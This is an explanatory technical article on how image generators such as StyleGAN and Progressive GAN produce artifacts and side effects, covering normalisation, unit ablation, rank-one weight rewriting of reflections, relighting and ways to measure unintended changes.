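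Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, explain why the spikes have to be small. If high values fill a share α of a map and the other values are negligible, their average after normalisation is about

√((1 − α) / α)

Smaller spikes stand out more after normalisation, with a value of 1.7 for a spike that covers a quarter of the map and almost 10 for one that covers 1%. Features such as eyes and mouths occupy larger areas of the coarse grids, so this affects them less.

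Tan and colleagues also ablated (switched off) units in a StyleGAN they had trained without noise, so that nothing random could interfere. When they ablated the unit that was most active at the artifact on the 8×8 grid, the artifact moved to another part of the picture. When they ablated the most active unit at the new place, the artifact moved again. On the 128×128 grid, ablating one unit at a time changed only the artifact's colour or texture, not its position. These results don't prove that the normalisation made the artifact move, since the convolutions could also have contributed.

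The retraining experiments by Tan and colleagues are more decisive. They trained the generator seven times with a different modification each time, including other training photographs, no noise and no styles. The artifacts vanished only when pixel normalisation replaced normalisation over the whole map, although the faces also looked worse. The results count against their claim that random noise triggers the artifacts. New noise moved the artifact in a given face, but the generator trained without noise also had artifacts, so noise seems to influence where an artifact appears rather than whether there is one.

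Karras and colleagues could have left out the normalisation in StyleGAN2 altogether. But a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and without some correction, combining styles from different pictures at different layers no longer works properly. They replaced it with weight demodulation. The generator first multiplies the weights w by the styles, as before, and then divides them by the strength that the output should have on average:

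w″_ijk = s_i w_ijk / √(Σ (s_i w_ijk)² + ε)

The sum runs over all input units i and all positions k in the 3×3 neighbourhood, for one output unit j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula contains weights and styles but no feature map values, so forcing a unit high at one position no longer changes the scale at other positions. The edit can again spread only through convolutions and upsampling. With this formula, the droplets disappeared, while the FID hardly changed for faces (4.40 before, 4.39 after) and improved slightly for cars (3.27 to 3.04).

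A change to a style channel still affects the other units, because every style is in the sum, but the effect is usually small. If 512 input units have equally strong weights, doubling the style of one shrinks the weights of the other 511 by about 0.3% at every position.

Many diffusion models have a similar step, group normalisation, which computes its statistics over a group of units and all positions together. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) contrasts attention, which lets distant parts of a picture exchange information where this is useful, with normalisation over the whole picture, which forces them to interact whether it is useful or not. After controlling the size of the activations by other means, the researchers removed all group normalisation from their model and saw no obvious disadvantages.

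Similar problems occur in the autoencoders that compress and reconstruct pictures for diffusion models. *LiteVAE* (2024) links group normalisation in the decoder to feature maps in which some areas are much stronger than the rest. A modified convolution with a learned scale for each map made the maps more even and improved the reconstructions. *VIVAT* (2025) reports a "droplet artifact" that first appeared in a corner of the picture, which the researchers initially attributed to the way the borders were treated. Switching to a type of normalisation that varies from place to place helped to remove it. This fits the StyleGAN explanation but is weaker evidence for it, because the droplet may have had a different cause even though changing the normalisation helped.

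## Why can removing one object bring in another?

Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for each class of object in a generator of conference rooms. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only shrank the tables and chairs. When they ablated window units in generators for five types of scene, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced some of the windows.

The replacements are harder to explain. The researchers had only set window units to zero, yet a painting appeared, so the later layers must have turned the remaining activations into a different object. One possible cause is a calculation that the Progressive GAN repeats after every convolution.

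### Pixel normalisation

At each position of the grid, the generator divides every unit's value by the root mean square of all the units there:

b_j = a_j / √((1/N) Σ a_k² + ε)

Here a_j is the value of unit j before the division and b_j is its value afterwards. The sum runs over all N units, and the constant ε (10⁻⁸) prevents division by zero. Karras and colleagues added this step because competition between the generator and discriminator can drive the strength of their signals out of control. They were surprised that such a "heavy-handed constraint" did no apparent harm, and with most datasets it hardly changed the results.

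Suppose a layer has four units with the values (3, 1, 1, 1) at some position. The mean of the squares is 3, so the generator divides each value by the square root of 3, about 1.73, and gets (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If someone sets the first unit to zero before this step, the mean of the squares falls to 0.75 and the divisor falls to 0.87. The three unedited units then come out at 1.15, double their previous value.

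If the first unit helps draw a painting and the others help draw a wall, a door and a window, then removing the painting strengthens all three. Because the rescaling acts within a single position, the edit affects other concepts there but can't spread across the room the way it can with the first StyleGAN's normalisation.

The size of the effect depends on how active the ablated units were. If they hold a share s of the sum of squares at a position, the generator multiplies every other value there by 1/√(1 − s):

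| Share held by the ablated units | Increase in all other units |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 100% |

If all 512 units are equally active, 20 of them account for about 4% of the total activity. In the middle of a painting, the painting units could account for much more. Inserting an object has the opposite effect, because forcing units to high values raises the divisor and weakens everything else at that position. This may help a new window displace the wall.

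This rescaling multiplies all the remaining values by the same positive number, so a door unit at zero stays at zero. If a door appears, either there was already some door activity at that spot or the later layers produced it. The next layer's normalisation would also cancel most of a uniform increase, because doubling all of a layer's inputs roughly doubles both its outputs and the number they are divided by. The cancellation is incomplete because each layer adds constants that don't double, and each convolution mixes in neighbouring positions where the values may have grown by a different factor.

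### The difference-in-differences study

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, tried to isolate the contribution of pixel normalisation. They trained a Progressive GAN on images of conference rooms and ablated the 20 units with the highest average causal effect (ACE) on a class, such as chairs, paintings or ceiling lights.

An ordinary ablation changes both the units and the divisors that the generator computes from them. To separate the two, the researchers took the divisors, which they call normalising coefficients, from one run and imposed them on another in layers 4 to 13. Write u for the original units and u′ for the ablated ones, β for the original coefficients and β′ for those that follow from the ablation. There are then four possible pictures Y:

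| | Original coefficients | Coefficients after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | Y(β, u), the unedited picture | Y(β′, u), units intact but rescaled as if ablated |
| Ablated units | Y(β, u′), units off but no rescaling | Y(β′, u′), the ordinary ablation |

The quantity of interest is

Δ = [Y(β′, u′) − Y(β′, u)] − [Y(β, u′) − Y(β, u)]

Each bracket is the effect of switching the units off with the coefficients fixed, and Δ is how much that effect depends on the coefficients. Economists use the same calculation to compare, for example, the change in wages in a region with a new law with the change in a region without it.

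Liu and colleagues subtract whole pictures, but a single number is easier to follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that doors fill 2% of the unedited picture and 9% after the ordinary ablation. They fill 1% with the units off and the original coefficients, and 4% with the units on and the new coefficients. Then Δ = (9 − 4) − (1 − 2) = 6 percentage points, because turning the units off reduces the door area by 1 point with the original coefficients but increases it by 5 points with the new ones.

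In the example Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, switching off the painting units with the original coefficients removed the paintings and the wall around them, leaving a yellow background. With the coefficients from the ablation, switching off the same units replaced the paintings with wall, but also added doors where there should have been plain wall. The researchers conclude that pixel normalisation "in-paints" the area that an ablation would otherwise empty, sometimes with an object that doesn't belong there.

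### Type-1 and Type-2 entanglement

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways a removal can go wrong when the generator fills the area. In Type-1 entanglement, the generator fills it with more of the same class, so the object persists. Their example is chairs, and the leftover chair legs in the photo editor are a similar case. In Type-2 entanglement, it fills the area with something else, as when doors and windows appear after someone removes the paintings. Removing ceiling lights causes neither problem and leaves ordinary ceiling.

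The researchers explain which outcome occurs by looking at how the ACE for a class is distributed over the units. For chairs, the distribution is flat, and the units with high ACE account for no more than half of the total effect. Chairs remained even when they ablated the top 80 units. For paintings and lights, a few units have most of the effect, and ablating 20 or fewer removed the object.

A simple calculation shows how a flat distribution could keep the chairs from disappearing. Suppose 160 equally active units all help to draw a chair and nothing else is active at that position. Switching off 80 of them would halve the signal. Pixel normalisation then raises the other 80 by 41%, which brings the signal back to 71% of its original strength. The chair would be weaker but still there, much like the shrunken chairs in the pictures. But most of that 71% doesn't depend on normalisation, because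 the 80 units still on would keep half the signal without it.

When a few units have most of the effect, what appears after they are ablated depends on which other classes have a high ACE at the same place. At one position, paintings had the highest ACE, but windows, curtains and doors also scored high. After the ablation, wall replaced the painting, and curtains, doors and windows appeared around it. For the lights, the next candidate was the surrounding ceiling, so the replacement looked right.

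| ACE for the removed class | Next candidate at that place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Makes no difference | Object persists (Type-1) |
| Concentrated | A different object | New object appears (Type-2) |
| Concentrated | The existing surroundings | Clean removal |

This rule would be useful if one could apply it before making an edit. However, part of the explanation for the paintings uses ACE values measured after the ablation, when the values for wall, curtains, doors and windows had all risen. ACE measures how much of a class appears, so a high value for doors in a picture with new doors does little to explain why they appeared. A stronger test would be to take the ranking from unedited pictures, name the replacement in advance, and count how often the prediction is right.

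### Problems with the study

The evidence comes from one type of generator, one dataset and a few object classes. It consists mostly of example pictures, apart from the ACE values and the curves that show how much of an object remains as more units are removed. Liu and colleagues don't report how often doors appear when they remove paintings, how far the coefficients change, or whether removing 20 random units would also add doors.

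The mathematics also contains mistakes. According to the text, the coefficient rises when units are ablated, which strengthens the other units. By the paper's formula, the coefficient falls, and dividing by a smaller number strengthens them. The conclusion is right, so the mistake is probably in the wording, not the experiment. In the derivation of Δ, the last line reverses the sign of the line before it. For a picture with extra doors, that sign determines whether normalisation is described as having added or removed them.

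A more serious problem is the claim that Δ captures the effect of pixel normalisation without bias. The researchers assume that the picture is a sum of two parts:

Y(β, u) = φ(β, u) + θ(u)

They call φ the effect of pixel normalisation and θ the effect of everything else. Since θ depends only on the units, it cancels out of Δ. But any function of β and u can be written in this form, for example by setting θ to zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee that φ contains only normalisation. In the generator, normalisation divides the values in ten successive layers, with convolutions and activation functions in between, so its contribution can't simply be subtracted. Δ does measure how much the effect of the ablation depends on the coefficients, but that includes the effects of the convolutions on the rescaled values.

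Freezing the coefficients also puts the generator in a state that did not occur in training. If the ablated units were strong, the remaining values are unusually small, and no later layer restores them to their normal size. The yellow background may be the last layers' output when they receive almost no signal, in which case it is doubtful that the yellow picture shows the "real" effect of the ablation without normalisation. Imposing the new coefficients on intact units has the opposite problem, because it makes the values unusually large.

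The study still supports the modest claim that renormalisation helps fill the area with something that looks normal. The case that it determines why doors appear there is much weaker, because it rescales the door, wall and curtain units at a position in the same way, so the later layers must determine which object appears.

### How much does renormalisation matter?

Researchers have better measurements of a similar effect in language models. These networks keep a list of values for each position in a text, and they typically divide the list by a measure of its overall size, much as pixel normalisation does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of single attention heads, which are components that move information between positions. If S is the last divisor before the ablation and S′ the one after it, and no other component reacts,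 the score for the correct next word changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · (old score) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution)

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, whereas it would have changed by −0.5 without the rescaling. The 2% rescaling offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss because it strengthens everything else that supports the same word.

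Rushing and Nanda studied a head that showed the effect well. Setting its output to zero reduced the divisor in every case they examined, and replacing its output with its output from unrelated text did so in about 91% of cases. This matters for image generators because experiments on them usually set units to zero. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers, renormalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They recommend avoiding zeros or freezing the divisor, and Liu and colleagues had already done something close to the latter with pictures.

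Newer work suggests that other components often compensate more than the divisors do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three heads that help the language model GPT-2 small fill in the right name in a sentence. Removing all three barely hurts the answer because eight backup heads take over. When the researchers froze the divisors, the backup heads still gained about 80% as much importance after the removal as they do otherwise.

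Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found an even smaller role for renormalisation in models that judge statements true or false, where it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Some components went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, which renormalisation can't cause because it multiplies by a positive number. But they replaced a signal with its opposite rather than deleting it. They accept that renormalisation is a real factor in deletions, so their low figure doesn't apply to setting units to zero.

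Language models differ from image generators in many ways, so these percentages do not apply directly to generated images. They do show that one can measure the share of an effect due to renormalisation, and that this share can be well below the whole effect. The published pictures of the conference rooms do not show whether that share is large or small.

### Objects that define a scene

According to Bau and colleagues, the chairs mentioned earlier are hard to remove because the generator has learned to treat them as mandatory. They give the same explanation for bedroom windows, which they say modern building codes require.

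Pixel normalisation alone can't explain why windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, because both generators normalise in the same way. For Liu and colleagues' explanation to account for the difference, the ACE for windows would have to be concentrated in the conference-room generator and flat in the bedroom one, which would be easy to check.

The two explanations may be compatible. If almost every training photograph has chairs, nothing in training pushes the generator to control chairs with only a few units, so it may spread that control over many. A flat ACE distribution would then be how the lack of a choice about chairs appears inside the network. This is speculation, and the hypothesis itself is also speculative for now because it rests on a few object classes. The remark about building codes also doesn't establish how often windows appear in the training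 photographs, since a photograph of a bedroom need not show its window. One could test the hypothesis by comparing how often each class occurs in the photographs with how easily an ablation removes it.

The choice hypothesis accounts less well for replacements. A bedroom might need a window, but that doesn't explain why a painting should take its place. Together, the two groups' results show that removing windows can bring in paintings and vice versa. Both are framed rectangles on a wall, so perhaps the remaining units still cause the generator to draw such a shape, and the later layers determine which object it becomes.

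Pixel normalisation may help units correspond to objects. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the Progressive GAN: a baseline, one that also gave the discriminator information about how varied a batch of pictures was, and one that added pixel normalisation to that. With the extra information, units matched over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials. With pixel normalisation as well, 19% more units matched a semantic class.

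That doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. A unit can match doors very well in unedited pictures and still grow stronger when someone switches off the painting units next to it. More matching units could even make removal harder, if the extra units help draw the same object. But the 19% comes from comparing individual trained generators, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

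The same generators would allow a more direct test of the in-painting claim than freezing coefficients, because each generator would work as it was trained to. One could remove the paintings from a generator trained with pixel normalisation and from one trained without it, choosing the units separately for each, and count the new doors and windows. If these appeared about equally often in both, pixel normalisation could not be the main cause.

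## Are added reflections errors or knowledge of how scenes look?

A painting that appears where a window used to be is clearly a mistake, but a reflection on a tabletop under a new window may not be, because a real window would probably have caused one too.

The generator may have learned something about how windows light a room, in which case its layers combine the position of the window with the position and material of other surfaces, and brighten the places the light would reach. Or it may have learned only that photographs with windows tend to have bright patches on tables, so it adds a patch whenever the window units are active. Both would produce the same picture in an ordinary kitchen with a shiny worktop below the window, but different pictures in a room with a matte table or a window in an unusual place. The generator may also have learned something in between, such as putting reflections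 below windows regardless of what the table is made of.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues favour the idea that the generator has learned about light. They write that their kitchen generator contains a rule that approximates how light travels through a scene. Their main evidence is that they could reverse the rule, an experiment Bau's slides call "Changing a model of physics".

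### A layer as a memory

The method treats the weights of a convolutional layer as a memory. At each position of the grid, the layer receives one number from every unit in the layer before. This list of numbers is the key, k. The layer multiplies it by its weights to get a value, v, which is a 3×3 patch of numbers for each output unit, and adds up the patches where they overlap. If W is the matrix of all the weights, then

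v = Wk

In the sixth layer of the kitchen generator, where the reversal took place, each key has 512 numbers and each value has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608, so W contains about 2.4 million weights. Similar places in different pictures tend to have similar keys, so an entry in the memory might be a rule such as "at a place like the top of a tower, draw a spire".

If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the matrix W = Σ v_i k_iᵀ would store every pair perfectly, because multiplying it by one key cancels all the other terms. But there is room for only 512 such keys. A generator needs many more, so the keys overlap and the memory is approximate. Bau and colleagues assume that training has found the weights W₀ with the smallest total squared error, Σ ‖v_i − Wk_i‖². With all the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of V, setting the derivative to zero gives

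W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

Now suppose someone wants the key k\* to produce a new value v\*, while the other entries change as little as possible. The new weights W₁ should minimise the same error, subject to W₁k\* = v\*. This is a constrained least-squares problem, and the constraint adds one term to the equation:

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Here Λ is a list of 4,608 unknown numbers. Subtracting the equation for W₀ and writing C for KKᵀ gives

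W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k\*

The change Λdᵀ has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same list d. The condition W₁k\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (dᵀk\*)

Any other key k now produces its old value plus Λ(dᵀk). The edit therefore adds the same pattern Λ everywhere, scaled by the score dᵀk.

The matrix C keeps this score low for common keys. Suppose each key has only two numbers, the first often large and the second usually small, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k\* = (1, 1), d is (0.01, 1). A place with the key (1, 0) then gets about 1% of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) gets about 99%. Without C, each would get half. The update therefore mostly affects places that share the unusual part of k\*, rather than those that share only its common part.

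A real layer also has an activation function and other nonlinear steps, so the researchers fix d and find Λ by gradient descent. They tested the approach by replacing domes with spires in 10,000 pictures from a StyleGAN2 church generator, using ten directions instead of one. They measured changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, where zero means no difference:

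| What the method could change | Dome area correctly changed | Difference outside domes |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, in ten directions | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| One layer, in any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Restricting the directions reduced changes elsewhere by more than 90% and made the edit work better. In a similar test that made faces smile, the restriction again greatly reduced changes elsewhere but produced fewer smiles. With the restriction, 84.4% of faces smiled, compared with 90.9% when the layer was changed freely and 78.4% before the edit.

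### Reversing the reflections

Bau and colleagues studied reflections using a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens. They generated 15 scenes with the window units on and again with them off. A person then marked areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions. An optimiser changed the weights of one layer so that the marked areas would be dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. Every ten steps, the program reduced the accumulated change to rank one. The researchers tried this separately at each layer and kept the result for layer 6, which came closest to the target.

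In the published examples, the reflection now appeared in rooms without windows instead of rooms with them. The window units still controlled whether the windows appeared.

The formula above helps explain how one small change can both darken and brighten reflections. The edit adds the pattern Λ in proportion to the score dᵀk, which can be positive or negative. If Λ darkens reflections, and the score is positive in rooms with a window and negative in rooms without one, the edit darkens the table when there is a window and brightens it when there isn't.

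In the original generator, the window units switch on both a window and its reflection, but a change to a later layer can remove the reflection without removing the window or changing the window units. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't store the two as a single item. The reflection is therefore a side effect that depends on how later layers use the signal from the window units.

The reversal is much weaker evidence that the generator has learned about light. If it had learned only that windows and bright tables go together, it would also have to store that association in its weights, and an optimiser could reverse it in the same way. The experiment also does not prove that the original rule is in layer 6, because a change there could cancel the effect of a rule stored in another layer.

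The evaluation is also limited. The researchers measured the domes and smiles over 10,000 pictures, but published only examples for the reflections. They don't report how often the reversal worked in new kitchens or how much else changed. A rank-one change to this layer has about 5,100 adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 15 scenes, so the optimiser could have found a change that works mainly for those scenes. The least-squares argument is weaker here than for the domes, because the optimiser chose the direction, whereas the researchers calculated the one for the domes from C and a key.

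The researchers don't report the layer or the positions at which they switched the window units, so it is hard to tell what kind of "rule" the optimiser reversed. If they switched the units at layer 4, as in the photo editor, the signal would have spread only 32 pixels beyond the edited cells by the end of layer 6, and a table farther away would still have the same values with or without a window. The change in layer 6 would then have to alter the signal near the window, and later layers would carry it to the table. If they switched the units over a larger area, the signal could have reached the table directly.

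### Doors that don't appear in the sky

Experiments that inserted doors in pictures of churches also suggest that later layers take the surroundings into account. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their usual level for doors, at one position at a time. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there were already windows or bricks, but not in the sky or on trees. The inserted values were always the same, yet each new door suited its building in size, angle, material and style. In one example, the intervention enlarged an existing door.

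In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position of the 8×8 grid in 10,000 pictures and counted new door pixels with a segmentation network. Doors were easiest to add on top of a window and "nearly impossible" to add in trees or sky. The two studies chose the door units by different methods and forced them to different levels, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a particular method or level.

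A segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs might fail to recognise a door in the sky. But the door units also had a weaker effect on the later layers in such places, which suggests that the doors really are missing.

A generator that had learned only that doors go with bricks would also leave the sky without a door, but it would not necessarily turn a door to match the angle of the wall. This generator does, so it seems to have learned more than which objects occur together. That makes it more plausible that reflections also depend on their surroundings, but it is not evidence that the generator can work out where light falls.

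The context is also hard to override. Bau's slides use the heading "A difficult case" for an attempt to rewrite a generator so that a patch of sky above a rooftop becomes a door.

### Changing the lighting in StyleGAN

If a generator has learned about lighting, it should be possible to change the light in a room while the furniture and paint stay the same. Bhattad and Forsyth (2022), in *StyLitGAN*, searched for such changes in StyleGAN. They looked for fixed lists of numbers, called directions, to add to the codes from which the generator computes its styles. A separate network splits each picture into three parts:

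picture = A × S + G

A is the albedo (the colour of the surfaces themselves), S is the shading and G is the gloss. The search looks for directions that change the shading and gloss a lot and the albedo very little. It used 2,000 generated pictures, and the researchers kept 16 directions that also work on other pictures from the same generator.

Some directions switch on bedside lamps, and others strengthen the light from a window. In a later version of the paper, Bhattad, Soole and Forsyth point out soft shadows, glossy highlights and light that bounces from one surface to another. The search used no examples of the same room under different lights, so the ability to draw these effects must come mainly from the generator.

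To check that surface colours stayed the same, the researchers compared small patches around 100 points in each picture before and after relighting. Their score ignores smooth changes in brightness across a patch, so it should respond to new paint but not to a brighter lamp. They found that directions that produced more varied lighting usually changed the surface colours more. However, the score could also count a change in the colour of the light as a change in surface colour, for example when one of the directions switches on an orange lamp.

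Bhattad and Forsyth also report very small local changes in the shapes of objects in their videos, and larger unwanted changes with some other ways of splitting the picture. An indirect test suggests that the shapes are stable enough to be useful. Bhattad and colleagues further trained a network that estimates which way surfaces face, so that it would give the same estimates for relit versions of a generated room. On photographs of 30 real rooms, each under 25 kinds of lighting, its estimates varied less with the lighting than before, and the improvement was comparable to that from training on real photographs. If relighting had seriously distorted the generated rooms, this training should have helped much less.

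These results show that StyleGAN can change the lighting with little change to the room. Other lighting edits may change the room more, because the researchers searched for directions that preserve surface colour. Another method, GAN-control, changed the whole layout of bedrooms when Bhattad and colleagues used it to alter the light. StyLitGAN can also add things that nobody asked for. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) describes a different relighting model as somewhat less prone to "invent luminaires" (lamps and other light sources).

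Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, found that a single style channel can control a lamp. In one generated bedroom, they marked the light that a lamp cast on the wall, but not the lamp itself. They then set each of the 5,120 style channels to zero in turn and picked the one that changed the marked area most. This channel also brightened lamps and the light around them in other bedrooms. With a similar search, they found a separate channel for light from windows.

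In this generator, the value of one channel controls both the lamp and its glow on the wall. This is entanglement by the definition used here, although most people would want the two to change together. The link worked less well when the researchers turned the channel down far enough to make it negative, which often left an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp.

They also made a rare comparison with real light, using 206 pairs of photographs of rooms taken from a fixed camera with different lamps on. They tested how well a program could predict the room with all its lights on. StyleGAN reproduces real rooms poorly, so they used its pictures to train a second network that edits photographs directly. This network had a mean squared error of 0.084, against 0.115 and 0.153 for two methods that first reconstruct the photograph in StyleGAN. The improvement is clear, but much of it probably comes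 from better reconstruction rather than better lighting. The comparison also omits the error from leaving the photograph unchanged, which would show how much of the new light the network predicted correctly.

In one example, the second network switched off a torch but left its light on the table. In another, it lit up a cat. These are failures of the second network, so they don't prove that StyleGAN would make the same mistakes.

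### How to test a reflection

Light from a real window follows rules that one can check in a picture. The following tests would help show whether a generator follows them too:

| Test | What real light would do | Results for window units |
|---|---|---|
| Change the material of the table | Give a clear reflection on polished stone and little or none on cloth | Examples on shiny tabletops, but no published comparison with matte ones |
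| Compare surfaces at different angles | Reflect the window only where the angles allow it | No published test |
| Move the window | Move the reflection with it | No published test |
| Remove the window | Remove its reflection | Partly tested, in the 15 pairs of kitchens |

The 15 pairs in the removal test show that removing a window can remove a reflection, but not how often it fails to, because the person who marked them looked for areas where the reflected light differed.

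Moving the window would probably be the most informative test, because geometry predicts where the reflection should go. On a polished horizontal table, the reflection appears where a straight line from the camera to the window's mirror image below the table crosses the tabletop. If the camera is a height h above the table, the window a height H above it, and the horizontal distance between them D, the distance from the camera to the reflection is

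D × h / (h + H)

Suppose the camera is 0.6 metres above the table and the window is 0.9 metres above it and 4 metres away. The reflection should be 1.6 metres from the camera. If the window moves up by half a metre, the reflection should move to 1.2 metres, which is lower in the picture. If the window moves sideways along the back wall, the reflection should stay directly below it, as long as the camera is level. Checking this doesn't require knowing the distances. A generator that has only learned to brighten tables when there is a window might leave the bright patch where it was.

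The table also has to be within the 62 pixels that an edit at layer 4 of the Progressive GAN can reach, because the edit couldn't add a reflection farther away, whatever the generator had learned. Ideally, the test would also include arrangements that are rare in the training photographs, because a generator could pass in common kitchens just by having memorized where reflections usually are.

*Reflecting Reality* (2024) examines the geometry of reflections more directly by comparing how several diffusion models fill in an object's reflection in a mirror. One of the models without special training put a lipstick in the wrong place, and another drew two reflections where there should have been one. A model with additional training on mirrors drew plausible reflections, but some were the wrong size. Since a convincing reflection can still be wrong, there is reason to measure the reflections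 in the kitchens as well as look at them.

### The cost of protecting everything outside the mask

Many editing methods treat every change outside the edit region as an error. This removes distortions, but it also removes correct shadows and reflections.

Bau and colleagues suggest that a user of their photo editor could add a lit lamp to a bedroom. The lamp should brighten the wall behind it. But if its glow brightens 500 pixels outside the brush strokes by 40 levels each, the slow version of the editor penalises the glow exactly as much as a stain that changes the same number of pixels by the same amount. The edited photo may therefore show a lit lamp next to a wall that it doesn't brighten.

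The same problem affects how researchers score edits. When Bau and colleagues replaced domes with spires, they counted any difference outside the domes as undesired. A spire should cast a narrower shadow than a dome, but a method that drew the narrower shadow on the roof would score worse than one that kept the dome's shadow.

Cui and colleagues used a less strict mask. To brighten one lamp in a generated bedroom, they changed the lighting channel only in a circle around it, with a radius 1.5 times the lamp's height or width, whichever was larger. The effect fades with distance from the centre. The mask applies to the generator's feature maps, not the finished picture, so later layers can still spread light beyond the circle. In their example, the left lamp became brighter and the right one didn't change. But this kind of mask can let distortions through.

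## How are side effects measured?

Most measurements of side effects start with two pictures generated from the same random code, one with the chosen units changed and one without. Every difference between the pictures comes from the intervention because nothing else differs between the two runs. Reducing tens of thousands of pixel differences to a few useful numbers is harder. Researchers count objects, compare pixels or run a classifier on both pictures, and these methods can give different results for the same edit.

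### Counting objects of other classes

Researchers normally report the average causal effect (ACE) for the class they chose the units for, but the formula works for any class that the segmentation network can recognise. The network Bau and colleagues used in *GAN Dissection* labels 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. One could therefore calculate the ACE of the window units for doors, paintings and every other class it labels. A clearly negative value for paintings would mean that paintings take up more of the picture when the window units are off, as happens when a painting replaces a window.

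Such a list can still miss side effects, because the ACE compares pictures with the units forced on to pictures with the units forced off, without comparing either to the unedited picture. In an invented example, paintings fill 3% of unedited kitchen pictures and 5% after either intervention. The ACE for paintings is then zero, although both interventions added paintings. Comparing the result of each intervention with the unedited picture avoids this.

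When Bau and colleagues insert an object, they count its class only at the position where they intervene, so a change elsewhere in the image doesn't affect the score. Finding non-local effects requires counting objects at all the other positions too.

Some off-target effects are unavoidable. If the segmentation network gives every pixel exactly one object label, removing trees must increase the area of something else, usually the wall or sky behind them. The ACE can also miss side effects because it is an average. A class that grows in half the pictures and shrinks by as much in the other half has an ACE of zero.

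### Maps of where the picture changes

An influence map needs no object labels. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, define it for a set of units U as

IM(U) = E |Y(z₁, with U from z₂) − Y(z₁)|

Y(z₁) is the ordinary picture from the random code z₁. The other picture uses the same code, but the units in U take the values they have when the generator runs on a second random code, z₂. The formula averages the absolute change at each pixel over many random pairs of codes. Averaging over red, green and blue gives a single heat map, and averaging the heat map over all pixels gives one number for the units' total influence.

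Taking the values from a second picture has an advantage over using zeros or a high constant, because the units in U do take those values together in normal operation. However, the generator may never produce them in combination with the values of the other units. The influence map averages absolute changes so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. If an intervention brightens the worktop by 10 levels in half the pictures and darkens it by 10 in the rest, the plain average is zero, but the influence map has a value of 10.

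These maps are easiest to read when objects appear in the same place in every image. In portraits with the same framing, a bright patch around the mouth is easy to interpret. In kitchens, the tables could be anywhere, so averaging would blur the reflections on hundreds of tabletops into a faint haze. Aligning the maps on the edit region before averaging might help.

Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, use a similar map for a different intervention. They change the weights θ of a StyleGAN2 layer instead of its units, moving them a distance t in some direction ξ. At each pixel they average

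‖G_{θ+tξ}(z) − G_θ(z)‖²

over 1,600 random codes and 20 shift sizes, evenly spaced from −100 to 100. That makes 32,000 comparisons for each map. For a direction that changes the length of the nose, the map also has slight changes at the eyes and mouth. The researchers' explanation is that extreme shifts push the nose over these parts of the face. For a direction that rotates car wheels, only the areas around the wheels change, although that map comes from a single car.

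Squaring the differences makes faint changes hard to see. An area that changes a tenth as much as the wheels has a hundredth of their value on the map and may look black. Squaring also gives large shifts more weight. If the change grows in proportion to the shift size t, the three largest of the ten sizes in each direction contribute about two-thirds of the total. The overlap between nose and mouth may therefore matter much less for a moderate edit than the map suggests.

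### Inside and outside the edit region

Suppose a 256×256 picture has a 64×64 edit region, and an edit changes pixels by an average of 40 grey levels inside the region and 4 outside it. The edit region has 4,096 pixels and the rest of the picture has 61,440.

| Measure | Inside | Outside | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change per pixel | 40 | 4 | Outside is a tenth as strong |
| Total change | 163,840 | 245,760 | 60% is outside |
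| Total squared change, if even within each area | 6,553,600 | 983,040 | 13% is outside |

The edit looks well contained when measured by change per pixel, but most of the total change is outside the edit region. Both measures are reasonable. The first shows how strong the side effect is at a typical spot, and the second shows how much of all the change was unintended. The second also depends heavily on the size of the edit region. With the same changes per pixel and a region of 128×128, only 23% of the change would be outside. It is best to report both figures along with the size of the region.

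Many editing studies measure only the part of the picture outside the edited region. *Agent Banana* (2026) proposes background-only versions of three common scores, because scores for the whole picture penalise the requested change as much as damage to the background. The three are the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and LPIPS, both mentioned earlier, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. PSNR responds to any change in pixel values, while LPIPS is meant to follow what people notice, so a slight dimming of the whole room might register more clearly in PSNR.

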